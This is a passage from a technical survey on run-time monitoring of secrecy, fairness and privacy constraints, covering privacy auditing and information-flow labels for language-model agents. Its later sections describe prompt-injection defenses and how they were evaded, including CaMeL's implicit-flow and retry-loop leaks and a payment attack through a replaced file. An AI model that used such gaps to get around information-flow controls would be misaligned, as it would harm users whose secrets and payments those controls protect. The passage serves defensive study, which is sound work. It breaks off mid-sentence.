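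How much the monitor can discard depends on the requirement. In the one-bit example, it has to keep only the first trajectory, because every later run must publish the same bit. If the agent also receives a public question and must give the same answer whatever the secret is, the monitor has to keep one answer for each distinct question. In the worst case, it has to keep every trajectory.

Finkbeiner and colleagues give an example from a conference management system, where every paper an author submits must be visible to all committee members one step later. If one author submits papers at steps 2 and 3 and another submits only at step 2, the monitor can discard the second author's trajectory, because any committee member's trajectory that conflicts with it also conflicts with the first author's.

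Trajectories that begin the same way can also share storage and checks until they differ. Finkbeiner and colleagues added this sharing to the second version of their tool and compared the two versions on simulated hardware circuits.

| Circuit | Trajectories | Automaton copies, first version | Automaton copies, second version | Time, first version | Time, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
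| Exclusive-or | 1,000 | 499,500 | 127 | 16.9 s | 1.6 s |
| Multiplexer | 1,000 | 499,500 | 32 | 14.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Smaller counter test | 1,142 | 887,902 | 22,341 | 15.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Larger counter test | 1,636 | 1,659,446 | 2 | 28.7 s | 0.4 s |

These circuits have short, repetitive trajectories. Conversations with a language-model agent seldom share more than their first few words, so the same method would probably save much less for such conversations.

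In *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*, Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021) prove how hard it is to check a growing log of past trajectories. If the log merges only shared beginnings, the working memory needed beyond the log itself grows logarithmically with the log's size, even when the requirement is that a matching trajectory exists. A log that also merges shared endings can be smaller but is harder to check. For noninterference in nondeterministic systems, checking such a log is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. These results concern only whether the trajectories in the log satisfy the requirement so far.

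The same paper describes a real leak in EDAS, a conference management system that showed authors a table of their submissions. Even while a paper's official status was still pending, the column for the conference session contained "not yet assigned" if the paper had been accepted and nothing if it had been rejected. Authors could therefore work out the decision early by comparing rows.

To check individual fairness, a monitor looks for two similar people who received different decisions. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that stores every past decision and searches for close matches whenever a new one arrives. With d features per person, a simple search at the nth decision takes time proportional to d × n. For 100 features and a million past decisions, that is 100 million comparisons of single numbers. A k-d tree, a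 standard index for such searches, replaces n by n^(1−1/d), but with 100 features this only reduces a million to about 870,000.

The search is still practical, and the computation it needs does not depend on how complex the model is. For models with more than 350 million parameters, Gupta and colleagues' tool took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision. It found many violations even in models trained to treat similar inputs alike. But a run without alarms shows only that no two similar applicants in that run were treated differently. Monitoring group fairness needs far less storage, because a monitor can keep a few running statistics and discard the individual decisions.

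Some requirements concern whole sets of trajectories, such as those about a group of agents' common knowledge. After n trajectories, a monitor may have to consider 2ⁿ sets. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that no algorithm can monitor such requirements in general when trajectories keep arriving. Its monitor can still reach definite verdicts on requirements where later trajectories can't overturn them.

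### Reading the program

A gray-box monitor combines observed trajectories with an analysis of the program that produces them. For example, if it can read the instruction "publish h", it can report that the copying policy violates generalised noninterference.

Stucki and colleagues built such a monitor for data minimality, the principle that a program should collect only the data it needs. They require that any two different values of an input lead to different results for at least one setting of the other inputs. Otherwise the program does not need to distinguish the two values.

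Their main example is a program that calculates a road toll from the number of passengers and the hours at which a car passes three stations. In the log, one car passes the first station at 20:00 and another at 2:00. The night rate applies at both hours, so replacing one with the other can never change the toll, and the monitor reports a violation after reading these two trajectories. The proof came from the program's code, because the two cars also differed in their other inputs and their tolls alone could not show that the change of hour had no effect.

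The tool took about 31 seconds to analyse the toll program, and the monitor then found violations in random logs of 100 trajectories in 0.6 seconds. When the logs contained only data that the program needed, the monitor ran for 30 to 51 seconds without reaching a verdict. It could not have reached one if there were infinitely many possible inputs, because no finite log can then prove that a program is data-minimal. If a program has loops, the user must either describe what each loop does or let the tool analyse only a fixed number of repetitions.

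An overseer can use this method on the ordinary software around an agent, but can hardly use it on a large neural network. According to Gupta and colleagues, methods that verify robustness usually fail on networks with more than 1,000 neurons.

### Building the missing trajectory

Chalupa and colleagues generalise this approach. Their monitors use a generator, a function that takes observed trajectories and constructs others to compare with them. When generalised noninterference requires a trajectory with "h=1, a=0", the monitor gets it from the generator instead of waiting to observe one.

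To prove that a matching trajectory exists, the monitor needs a generator that returns only trajectories the system can produce. If the generator returns an impossible one, the monitor can miss a leak. To prove that no match exists, the monitor needs a generator that covers every trajectory the system can produce, at least in the respects that the requirement compares. If the generator misses some, the monitor can raise a false alarm.

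The evaluation used 30 small programs, some of which contained known types of security flaw. For each program, the monitor received 200 trajectories, and the generator searched the program's code for the missing ones. A simpler monitor, which treated every missing trajectory as a violation, gave false alarms on several programs where the generator prevented them. The generator also often made monitoring faster, but on one program it raised the time from about 8 to 25 seconds because it had to search many possible paths.

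Constructed trajectories also help with requirements on pairs of trajectories, even though observation alone could in principle be enough. In another experiment, a robot moved around a grid of 100 cells. Its public input was a list of areas to pass through, and its secret was its destination cell. An observer could see only which area the robot was in. To prove a leak, the monitor needed two runs with the same public list but different visible routes.

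A monitor that only observed runs could need hundreds of them to find a violation, and it often stopped after 2,048 without finding one. It never found one when the public list had more than nine areas, because the same list hardly ever came up twice. When a generator sampled other runs for the same list, the monitor typically needed to observe only one or two runs.

### Running the agent again with a different secret

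The simplest generator of comparison trajectories is the agent itself. An older technique, secure multi-execution, runs a second copy of a program with the same public inputs and a default value in place of the secret. Comparing the public outputs of the two copies can expose a leak. If the copying policy produces "h=1, a=1" and the default is 0, the second copy publishes 0, which proves that the output depends on the secret. If the real secret is also 0, the two runs are identical and the comparison misses the leak.

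For a randomised policy, the rerun must also reuse the first run's random choices. Otherwise the coin-tossing policy publishes a different bit half the time and looks as if it leaks.

Rerunning an agent with a different secret but the same random choices is a stricter test than probabilistic noninterference. Suppose an agent holds a secret bit h and tosses a fair coin, publishing h on heads and the opposite bit on tails. An outsider who can't see the coin learns nothing about h, because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever h is. But if h changes and the coin toss stays the same, the output always changes. A paired rerun therefore shows whether the agent uses the secret, which an agent can do without revealing the secret to an outsider.

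In *CascadeLedger*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply paired reruns to a program that decides whether to pay for a larger language model's answer to a question. The program must not base this choice on the correct answer or on model outputs it has not yet paid for. The audit changes one hidden item, holds the visible data and random seed fixed, and checks whether the program's next choices change before that item becomes visible. Together with log checks, the audit detected 99.8% of the cases in which the researchers had made the program read hidden data without logging it, and it raised no false alarms. They stress that a pass applies only to the hidden items, values and random seeds that the audit tried.

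If the overseer can't hold the random choices fixed, a control run helps. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies why agents fail at tasks, repeats an agent's recorded actions to return a simulated environment to an earlier state, and checks that every observation matches byte for byte. It then lets the agent continue once with a changed action and once with the original one. The run with the original action shows how much the outcome varies by chance.

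### When the alternative never happened

An overseer who controls an agent's software can usually rerun its decisions with altered inputs. The agent itself can rarely return to the same situation. After rejecting an applicant, for example, a lending agent can't meet the same person again on the same day with a different ethnicity, and a sufficiently similar applicant may not appear for years. *AgentSentry* (2026) uses reruns to detect malicious instructions hidden in the web pages or files that an agent reads. It repeats the agent's next step with altered inputs while suppressing side effects, such as sending an email.

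Rerunning only the latest decision can miss a leak if the agent has a memory. The agent may copy a secret into its notes at step 3 and publish it from there at step 10. Changing the original secret at step 10 would leave the notes as they were, so the rerun has to start at step 3. The overseer then needs to know how the world would have responded between those steps. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents that manage communication networks. The agent's alternative actions can be studied because its internal workings are usually accessible, but studying the network's alternative responses requires a simulator.

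Checking noninterference often takes less than that. The overseer can give the rerun agent the responses recorded in the original run. These responses remain correct as long as the agent takes the same actions, the secret affects the world only through the agent, and the world's own chance events stay the same. The first different action shows that the agent used the secret, and if an outsider can see that action, the overseer doesn't need a simulator. If the difference is an internal step, such as another database search, the recorded responses no longer apply.

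Two runs can diverge quickly after their first difference. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) took a web agent's chosen action off its list of options and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared only about half their words. Later differences between such runs may come from the changed surroundings rather than directly from the original change.

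A rerun is less informative for the other constraints. For differential privacy, the overseer can change one person's record and rerun the mechanism, but each run gives only one output, not the output probabilities that must be compared. For counterfactual fairness, the overseer needs a causal model to decide what to change before the rerun.

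## Testing privacy and fairness from samples

Demographic parity and differential privacy limit the probabilities of outputs, and an overseer can estimate a probability from observation only by repeating the experiment and counting the results. A bank that approves each applicant independently with probability 1/2 satisfies demographic parity, yet in a log with 20 applicants from each of two groups, the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points or more about 27% of the time.

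The number of repetitions needed depends on whether the constraint concerns an average or a worst case. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, check both kinds from samples. For averages they use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of n independent observations is likely to be from the true value. For worst cases they use extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the most extreme values observed. Differential privacy is much harder to test than demographic parity because it is a worst case over all neighbouring datasets and all sets of outputs, whereas demographic parity compares two averages.

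### How many decisions a fairness estimate needs

If p is a group's true approval rate and p̂ is the rate among n of its applicants, Hoeffding's inequality is

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Suppose an overseer wants to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. Estimating each rate to within 0.05, with at most a 2.5% chance of a larger error, is enough. Setting t = 0.05 in Hoeffding's inequality and solving 2e^(−2nt²) = 0.025 gives n = ln 80 / 0.005, or about 880 decisions per group. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the rates lowers this to about 370 per group, because the two errors are unlikely to be large in opposite directions at the same time.

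Estimating the gap ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many decisions, so an estimate to within 0.01 would need about 88,000 per group by the first method. The smaller group usually determines how long the overseer waits. If it makes up 2% of applicants, the bank must decide about 44,000 applications before 880 of them come from that group. Testing equal opportunity takes longer still, because only applicants who would repay count.

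### Monitors that update after every decision

A run-time fairness monitor repeats this calculation as decisions arrive. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the simplest kind, which treats a group's decisions as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. This monitor stores the number of decisions and the share that were favourable, and reports an interval around that share. *FairMon* (2026) makes monitoring easier by letting users edit a fairness requirement and follow the measured values in line plots.

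The simple interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at any given moment. If a monitor runs forever and recomputes the interval after every decision, the interval will almost surely be wrong at some point, so an overseer who raises the alarm the first time it excludes parity will eventually accuse even a fair bank. Cano and colleagues therefore also give a wider interval, which has a 95% probability of being correct at all times at once. By their formula, 880 decisions per group determine the gap only to within about 0.21, and determining it to within 0.1 takes about 4,000 per group.

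Both intervals assume that each group's approval rate stays fixed. Suppose a bank approves 90% of applicants in generous periods and 10% in strict ones, spends equal time in each, and seldom switches. Its long-run rate is 50%, but a monitor that has seen only one generous period will report a rate near 90% with high confidence. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives monitors that work for such a bank even when they can't observe which kind of period it is in. The paper assumes that the bank has been running for a long time and that the overseer knows an upper limit τ on its mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the bank's starting state to stop affecting its behavior. By the formula that Cano and colleagues quote for this case, estimating a single rate takes 9τ times as many decisions as it would if the decisions were independent. With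 τ = 10, an estimate that would take 880 independent decisions takes about 79,000. Computation is much less of an obstacle, as the monitors took less than a millisecond to update after each observation.

A bank's decisions can also change the population it serves. A bank may lend at equal rates to eligible people from two groups, but if many borrowers in the poorer group default, that group's average credit score falls further. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, monitor the gap between the groups' average scores as it changes. They assume that each event's effect on the average is known. In a group of 1,000 people, for example, a default that lowers the borrower's score by one point lowers the average by 0.001. The monitor subtracts the accumulated changes from each new applicant's score, averages the results to estimate the group's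 initial average, and then adds the changes back to estimate the current one.

This method requires no knowledge of how the bank decides or who will repay. But the assumed changes must be correct, and they would not include a recession that lowered everybody's score.

If the overseer assumes nothing about how approval rates can change, no monitor can estimate the long-run rate. The bank may reject everyone in a group up to some point and approve everyone afterwards, and a log of rejections can't show whether that point lies ahead. The monitor can still compute the exact share of past applicants the bank approved, but that share may differ from the policy's long-run rate. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) point out that even a fair classifier can produce an arbitrarily biased short run of decisions. Their method overrides some decisions to keep the groups'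 approval rates in the log close together.

### Why privacy is harder to verify

An event with probability one in a billion barely affects an approval rate, but it can make a mechanism violate pure differential privacy. Suppose a mechanism always publishes 0, except that on one particular dataset it publishes 1 with probability 10⁻⁹. No neighbouring dataset produces a 1, so the mechanism doesn't satisfy pure differential privacy for any finite ε. A tester who runs it a million times on that dataset has about one chance in a thousand of seeing a 1. The probability could be even smaller, so no fixed number of runs can verify the guarantee.

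Gilbert and McMillan calculate how many queries it takes, in general, to verify a privacy guarantee. Their tester chooses datasets, queries the mechanism and sees only its outputs. It must accept any mechanism that satisfies the guarantee and reject any that is further than α from satisfying it, each with probability at least 2/3. The table gives the number of queries per dataset, up to constant factors, where n is the number of possible outputs and β is the smallest probability of any output on any dataset.

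| Guarantee | Tester knows nothing about the mechanism | Tester has an untrusted description of its output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pure differential privacy | Impossible | At least 1/(βα²); (ln n)/(α²β²) is enough |
| Approximate differential privacy | At least about n, and at least 1/α²; n/α² is enough | √n/α² is enough |

For the approximate version, α is an error in δ. With 1,000 possible outputs and α = 0.01, n/α² is 10 million queries per dataset, and a description of the mechanism reduces this to about 320,000. But Gilbert and McMillan recommend a δ of 10⁻⁸, which requires an α of about the same size, and 1/α² is then 10¹⁶. The tester would also have to repeat the queries for every dataset. Without a description of the mechanism, Gilbert and McMillan find only a weaker guarantee efficiently verifiable. This guarantee may fail on some unlikely datasets as well as on some unlikely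 outputs, and verifying it is efficient only if neither probability of failure has to be extremely small.

Gilbert and McMillan also prove that verifying a privacy guarantee is at least as hard as breaking it. If a tester needs r queries per dataset, for every mechanism it must reject, an attacker who sees r outputs can tell some pair of neighbouring datasets apart with probability at least 2/3.

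The reason is easiest to see for a mechanism that accepts only two datasets. Suppose its outputs follow distribution P on the first dataset and Q on the second, and that this breaks the guarantee by more than α. A second mechanism that uses P for both datasets is perfectly private. The tester must reject the first mechanism and accept the second, but they differ only in whether the outputs for the second dataset come from Q or P. An attacker can therefore run the tester on a series of r outputs and use its verdict to infer which dataset produced them.

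A strong privacy guarantee rules out even mechanisms that an attacker would need a vast number of outputs to break, so testing it takes at least that many queries. Only a weak guarantee can be tested quickly. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the verifier must accept a weak guarantee or the owner must reveal more about the mechanism, perhaps even its source code, which can sometimes expose a violation without any sampling.

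Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, consider an auditor who only has to check a mechanism on one fixed pair of neighbouring datasets. The auditor can keep the rate of false accusations below 5% without knowing anything about the mechanism. But then, for any number of outputs the auditor collects, some mechanism that badly violates the privacy guarantee will still pass at least 95% of the time.

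A serious privacy violation can escape an auditor who sees only samples. For example, suppose all 100-digit numbers are divided at random into two halves, and a mechanism publishes a random number from the first half on one dataset and from the second half on its neighbour. Anyone who knows the division can identify the dataset from a single output, but an auditor who doesn't know it sees only random numbers that almost never repeat. Shi and Ma show that an auditor can detect clear violations if the outputs have a suitably regular form, such as a true value plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size.

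### From a guess to a lower bound on ε

Refuting a guarantee is much easier than verifying it, because a single pair of neighbouring datasets is enough to refute it. Suppose someone claims that the policy in the one-bit example satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 1, treating the secret h as the protected record. An auditor runs the policy 100 times with each value of h and guesses that h = 1 whenever the policy publishes 1. If the policy publishes h nine times out of ten, the auditor might guess "1" in 90 of the runs with h = 1 and in 10 of the runs with h = 0.

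Differential privacy requires the first rate, the true positive rate, to be at most e^ε times the second, the false positive rate. Therefore

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate),

which is ln 9, or about 2.20. The observed rates may be off by chance, so the auditor replaces them with the least favourable values that fit the data at 95% confidence, 0.824 and 0.176. The bound then falls to about 1.54, which is still enough to refute the claim.

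The copying policy has no finite ε, but the same audit would give a lower bound of only about 3.3. The auditor would guess right every time, but couldn't rule out from 100 runs that the policy occasionally publishes the wrong bit. With 1,000 runs for each secret, the bound rises to 5.6.

Audits of machine learning apply this method to the training algorithm, which is usually DP-SGD. This algorithm limits how much any one training example can affect each update of the model and adds random noise to the update. A mathematical proof supplies an upper limit on ε, but an error in the proof or the code can make that limit wrong. The auditor proceeds as follows:

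1. Choose a training dataset and one extra example, called a canary.
2. Train many models with the canary and many without it.
3. Give each model a score, for example a higher one the better the model predicts the canary. Guess that the canary was in the training data if the score is above a threshold.
4. Count the right and wrong guesses and turn the two rates into a lower bound on ε.

If the lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, the auditor can reject the claim with 95% confidence. If it doesn't, a different canary, dataset or scoring method might still expose a violation. *DP-Auditorium* (Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2023) presents a library from Google that automates part of this search. One component estimates how much a mechanism's outputs differ between two neighbouring datasets, and another looks for the pair of datasets on which they differ most. Kong and colleagues stress that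 a mechanism that fails the test lacks the claimed guarantee, but passing is not enough evidence that a mechanism has it.

### Auditing from one training run

Training hundreds of models can be too expensive. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) obtains a lower bound on ε from a single run. This seems to contradict the claim that one trajectory can't show whether a system violates a privacy constraint.

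Their auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training one model, the auditor scores all the canaries, guesses that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest. Under pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

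Randomised response that uses up the whole of ε gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 3/4 when ε = ln 3. Steinke and colleagues prove that, for any k, r guesses about different canaries in the same run are no more likely to include at least k correct ones than r independent answers from randomised response are. The bound needs a small correction when δ is above zero.

If the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 800 are right, the success rate of 0.8 corresponds to ε = ln 4, or about 1.39. After allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least about 1.25. In an experiment with an image classifier, Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 1.8 on ε when the theoretical upper limit was 4. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

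The method works because the one run contains many small experiments. The coin tosses make the included and excluded canaries alike except by chance, so the auditor can compare the two sets within one model instead of comparing models. Likewise, a year of lending decisions can reveal a disparity between groups that a single decision can't. The auditor also needs the record of the coin tosses to check the guesses, because the finished model alone doesn't show which canaries were included.

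A one-run privacy audit fails if the run doesn't contain enough separate experiments. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) argues that an audit with n canaries in one run is possible only if n is large and the mechanism draws on at least n independent sources of noise. A mechanism that adds noise to one total and publishes the result has only one such source, so the auditor has to run it many times.

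Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, give three mechanisms that satisfy pure differential privacy for no finite ε, although even the best one-run audit can do little better than guess at random:

- The first picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor learns the result of one coin toss with certainty but nothing about the others, and one correct guess is weak evidence because a random guess is right half the time.
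- The second publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, 99 audits in 100 find nothing.
- The third takes a list of bits and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the bits but one can work out the last. The auditor has chosen all of them at random and must guess each one without knowing the others, so the output doesn't help.

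An auditor could detect the leak in the third mechanism with two runs, because changing one bit and keeping the rest always changes the output. Keinan and colleagues prove that audits with many runs can approach the true ε for any mechanism if the auditor chooses the right pair of datasets. One-run audits can do so only if the mechanism's leakage is close to its worst case often enough and the auditor can trace that leakage to individual examples.

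### Results from 2025 and 2026

Audits now get closer to the theoretical limit, especially white-box audits, in which the auditor sees the noisy updates at every step of training. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited an image classifier using one training run and obtained a lower bound on ε of about 6.7, against a theoretical value of 8. Two earlier one-run methods reached about 4.7 and 3.3.

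The improvement comes from using the scores themselves instead of reducing each to a guess of "in" or "out". A canary's score is the sum of small contributions from many training steps, so it approximately follows a bell curve. Agrawal and colleagues fit one curve to the included canaries and another to the excluded ones, and calculate ε from how much the two differ. Their bound therefore depends on the scores having this shape. They support this assumption with experiments and a proof for a simplified model of training.

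In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the final model or its predictions. This is more realistic for an outsider, but one-run black-box audits still fall well short of the theoretical limit. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports tight bounds from a single run in several scenarios, but Keinan and colleagues' examples show that no one-run method can be tight for every mechanism. Some researchers are trying to choose better canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimises them for auditors who see only the final model, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) looks for canaries that are easy to detect but don't obscure one another's effects.

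Many published bounds are also too high. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors often try many thresholds on the same scores and report the highest bound. Each bound is valid at 95% confidence if the auditor fixes its threshold in advance, but the highest of many is probably inflated by chance. An overseer who keeps recomputing a simple fairness interval as data arrive, and stops when it shows a violation, makes the same mistake.

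Dorseuil and colleagues repeated several audits and recalculated the bounds with valid methods. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions.

| Type of audit | Theoretical ε | Bound with the best-looking threshold | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, many runs | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| White-box, many runs | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| White-box, one run, method of Steinke and colleagues | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
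| White-box, one run, method of Steinke and colleagues | 8 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| Black-box, many runs | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Black-box, many runs | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

Among the valid bounds in the table, the black-box bound at a theoretical ε of 10 is closest to the limit, but that audit used 500 models trained with the canary and 500 without it, all from a starting point chosen to make leaks as visible as possible. At a theoretical ε of 1, the same kind of audit found very little. Part of the drop in every row occurs because the valid methods are conservative and give bounds that are too low more often than necessary.

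The error matters most when a regulator uses an audit to check a company's claim, because the regulator could wrongly accuse a company whose algorithm was correct. In simulations where Dorseuil and colleagues knew the true privacy level, the usual way of choosing a threshold gave a bound above that level in up to 19.4% of audits, although the stated confidence allowed only 5%. Collecting more samples made this worse. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on one part of the scores and calculating the bound on the rest. The auditor must also choose the method before seeing any scores, because picking the best of several valid bounds would bring back the same bias.

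## Replacing the constraint with a stricter rule on each trajectory

An overseer can avoid comparing trajectories by instead enforcing a rule that a single trajectory can break. The rule should be strict enough that every system that obeys it also satisfies the original constraint. Formally, the overseer looks for a trace property T such that every system whose trajectories all lie in T belongs to the hyperproperty H.

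In the one-bit example, T can't contain both "h=0, a=0" and "h=1, a=1", because the copying policy produces that pair. For the same reason, it can't contain both "h=0, a=1" and "h=1, a=0". If the agent must be able to act under either secret, only the rules "always publish 0" and "always publish 1" remain. Each guarantees secrecy but forbids the other constant policy and the coin toss, which also leak nothing.

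Recording more information in each trajectory lets a designer write a less restrictive rule. If the log also records how the agent produced each published bit, then "h=1, a=1, computed from h" and "h=1, a=1, from a coin toss" are different trajectories, and a rule can forbid the first while allowing the second. Secret labels record where a value came from, privacy budgets track the privacy loss from each answer, and fairness shields keep a running count of decisions.

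### Secret labels

A label-tracking system labels every value a program handles. If the program adds a secret number to a public one, the system labels the sum secret. Only values without the secret label may go to a public output. This rule is a safety property of the labelled trajectory, since a violation happens at the step where a value labelled secret reaches a public output.

Labels also have to follow the program's decisions. The instruction "if h = 1, publish 1, otherwise publish 0" never copies h, and the constants 0 and 1 are public, but the output always equals h. This is called an implicit flow. The usual remedy is to label the program's current position too, so that everything the program writes or sends in a branch that depends on a secret counts as secret.

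This remedy fails if the system tracks only the branch that the program takes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, trace the classic counterexample to work by Fenton and Denning in the 1970s. With one secret bit h, it can be written as follows:

1. Set t = 1 and r = 1, both public.
2. If h = 1, set t = 0.
3. If t = 1, set r = 0.
4. Publish r.

| | h = 0 | h = 1 |
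|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Skipped, so t stays 1 and public | t becomes 0 and secret |
| Step 3 | r becomes 0 and stays public | Skipped, so r stays 1 and public |
| Step 4 | Publishes 0 | Publishes 1 |

The program publishes h, yet r has a public label in both runs. When h = 1, r reveals the secret because step 3 did not run, so a system that reacts only to executed instructions misses the leak. Detecting it requires knowing what the program would have done in the other run, but labels were meant to avoid that comparison.

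One solution is to analyse all the branches before the program starts. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has a language model write a complete plan in a small language that makes every branch explicit. The system then checks how labels spread through the plan before it runs any tool.

The other solution is Austin and Flanagan's "no-high-upgrade" rule, which stops a program at run time if it tries to change a public variable inside a secret branch. In the example, the run with h = 1 stops at step 2, while the run with h = 0 publishes 0. The program no longer publishes a 1, but an outsider who notices that it has stopped can still infer that h = 1. The rule therefore guarantees only termination-insensitive noninterference, which allows a program to leak information by whether it finishes, much as the progress-insensitive version allows leaks through silence.

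### Labels for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents use labels mainly against prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or file. Preventing prompt injection is also a kind of noninterference, with the attacker's text in place of the secret and sensitive actions such as payments in place of the public output. Many systems therefore track both whether a value is secret and whether it is untrusted, so that emails to outsiders don't contain secret values and payments don't depend on untrusted ones.

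FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, keeps a single label for everything the planning model has read and checks each tool call against that label. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. One turns the user's request into a program without reading any outside data, and the other reads the data but can't call tools.

Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL. It raised a variable's label only on the branch taken, so the classic counterexample worked against it. It also ran its label tracking inside a retry loop that no labels covered. Whether an attempt was blocked could reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker could extract the whole secret through repeated attempts. A leak of one bit per run is therefore tolerable only if the attacker can't keep repeating the run. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed agent loop, and its secrecy guarantee excludes implicit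 flows by design.

Garby and colleagues' own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which the conversation with the model has a label too. This label combines the labels of all the messages sent so far. The model's reply inherits it, and if the reply is code, the code runs under the same label. The system therefore doesn't have to track which part of the conversation influenced the reply. A program can query the model about untrusted text in a separate copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, so that the main conversation stays trusted.

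They prove a noninterference theorem for every program in this language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. Take two starting situations that differ only in their secrets, and let μ and ν give the probabilities of each public result. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem states that there is a single distribution ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that

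μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every public result q.

The policy that publishes h nine times out of ten would need ω(0) ≥ 0.9 and ω(1) ≥ 0.9, a total of at least 1.8, so the theorem rules it out. A program that publishes h half the time and otherwise never finishes needs only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the definition permits it even though every result it publishes reveals the secret. If all runs finish, μ and ν must be equal, which is probabilistic noninterference. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average probability that a run doesn't finish.

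The proof constructs ω from a hypothetical version of the program that skips each computation as soon as its label becomes secret, and continues with an empty value. This version never uses the secret, so it behaves the same whatever the secret is. It also produces each public result at least as often as the real program does.

Garby and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and the theorem applies to the program that actually runs the agent. The guarantee still depends on people labelling the data sources correctly and putting checks on the sensitive tools.

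### What label checks cost

Label checks forbid many harmless programs. They reject an agent that tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to publish h or its opposite, because its output depends on h. They even reject "if h = 1, publish 0, otherwise publish 0". For agents, a more serious problem is that many ordinary tasks require acting on outside data. An agent asked to pay an invoice has to take the account number from the invoice, which is untrusted.

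In tests of Girrens and Wang's system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, label checks reduced the success rate of attacks to zero. When there was no attack, the checks also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because they rejected plans that used untrusted data in sensitive actions.

LLMbda lets a program "endorse" untrusted data by relabelling it as trusted. For example, an agent may ask a model to sort an untrusted email into one of eight categories and then endorse the answer. The attacker can influence which category the agent uses, which gives them at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence, but can't insert new text. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't weaken secrecy, whatever untrusted data the attacker chooses.

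Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, was tested on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with nine attacks per task, and each combination was repeated three times. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool or file that the agent's plan would never use, so writing the plan before reading outside data was generally enough to stop it. The last column of the table covers the other 47. All the results are for one language model, MiMo-v2.5.

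| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks resisted in the harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 64.6% | 59.5% | 141 of 141 |
| Randori without endorsement | 54.2% | 56.2% | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL with its checks off | 70.8% | 72.2% | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL with its checks on | 37.5% | 41.5% | 141 of 141 |

The figures in the first column have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points because they come from only 16 tasks. The figures under attack have margins of about 7 points, so the drop CaMeL's checks cause under attack is unlikely to be due to chance. Randori also clearly outperforms CaMeL with its checks on, although the two systems enforce somewhat different policies.

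Across three language models, two of the 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan endorsed those contents, so the labels could not stop the payment. Without endorsement, both the attack and the legitimate task fail.

Labels can also make an agent less useful the longer it runs, because they only become stricter as it reads more. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that once its system blocks an action because the agent has read something too untrusted or too confidential, no further reading can unblock that action. The system lets the agent recover by reading suspect material in a temporary branch that returns only an answer in a fixed format, or by having an outside authority approve one specific action. The paper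 describes the result as authorised and audited release, not general noninterference.

Their paper also shows why a system has to consider an action's effects before allowing it. One of their test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check based only on what the agent has already read would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet.

In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argue that noninterference is too strict for language-model agents. Any word in a model's input may slightly affect any later word it produces, so a system that forbids all influence labels almost everything. They propose measuring the influence instead.

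A language model turns its input into lists of numbers called embeddings. Štorek and colleagues imagine adding a small random disturbance of variance τ to the embeddings of one passage, and ask how much the next word reveals about the disturbance. Their score is

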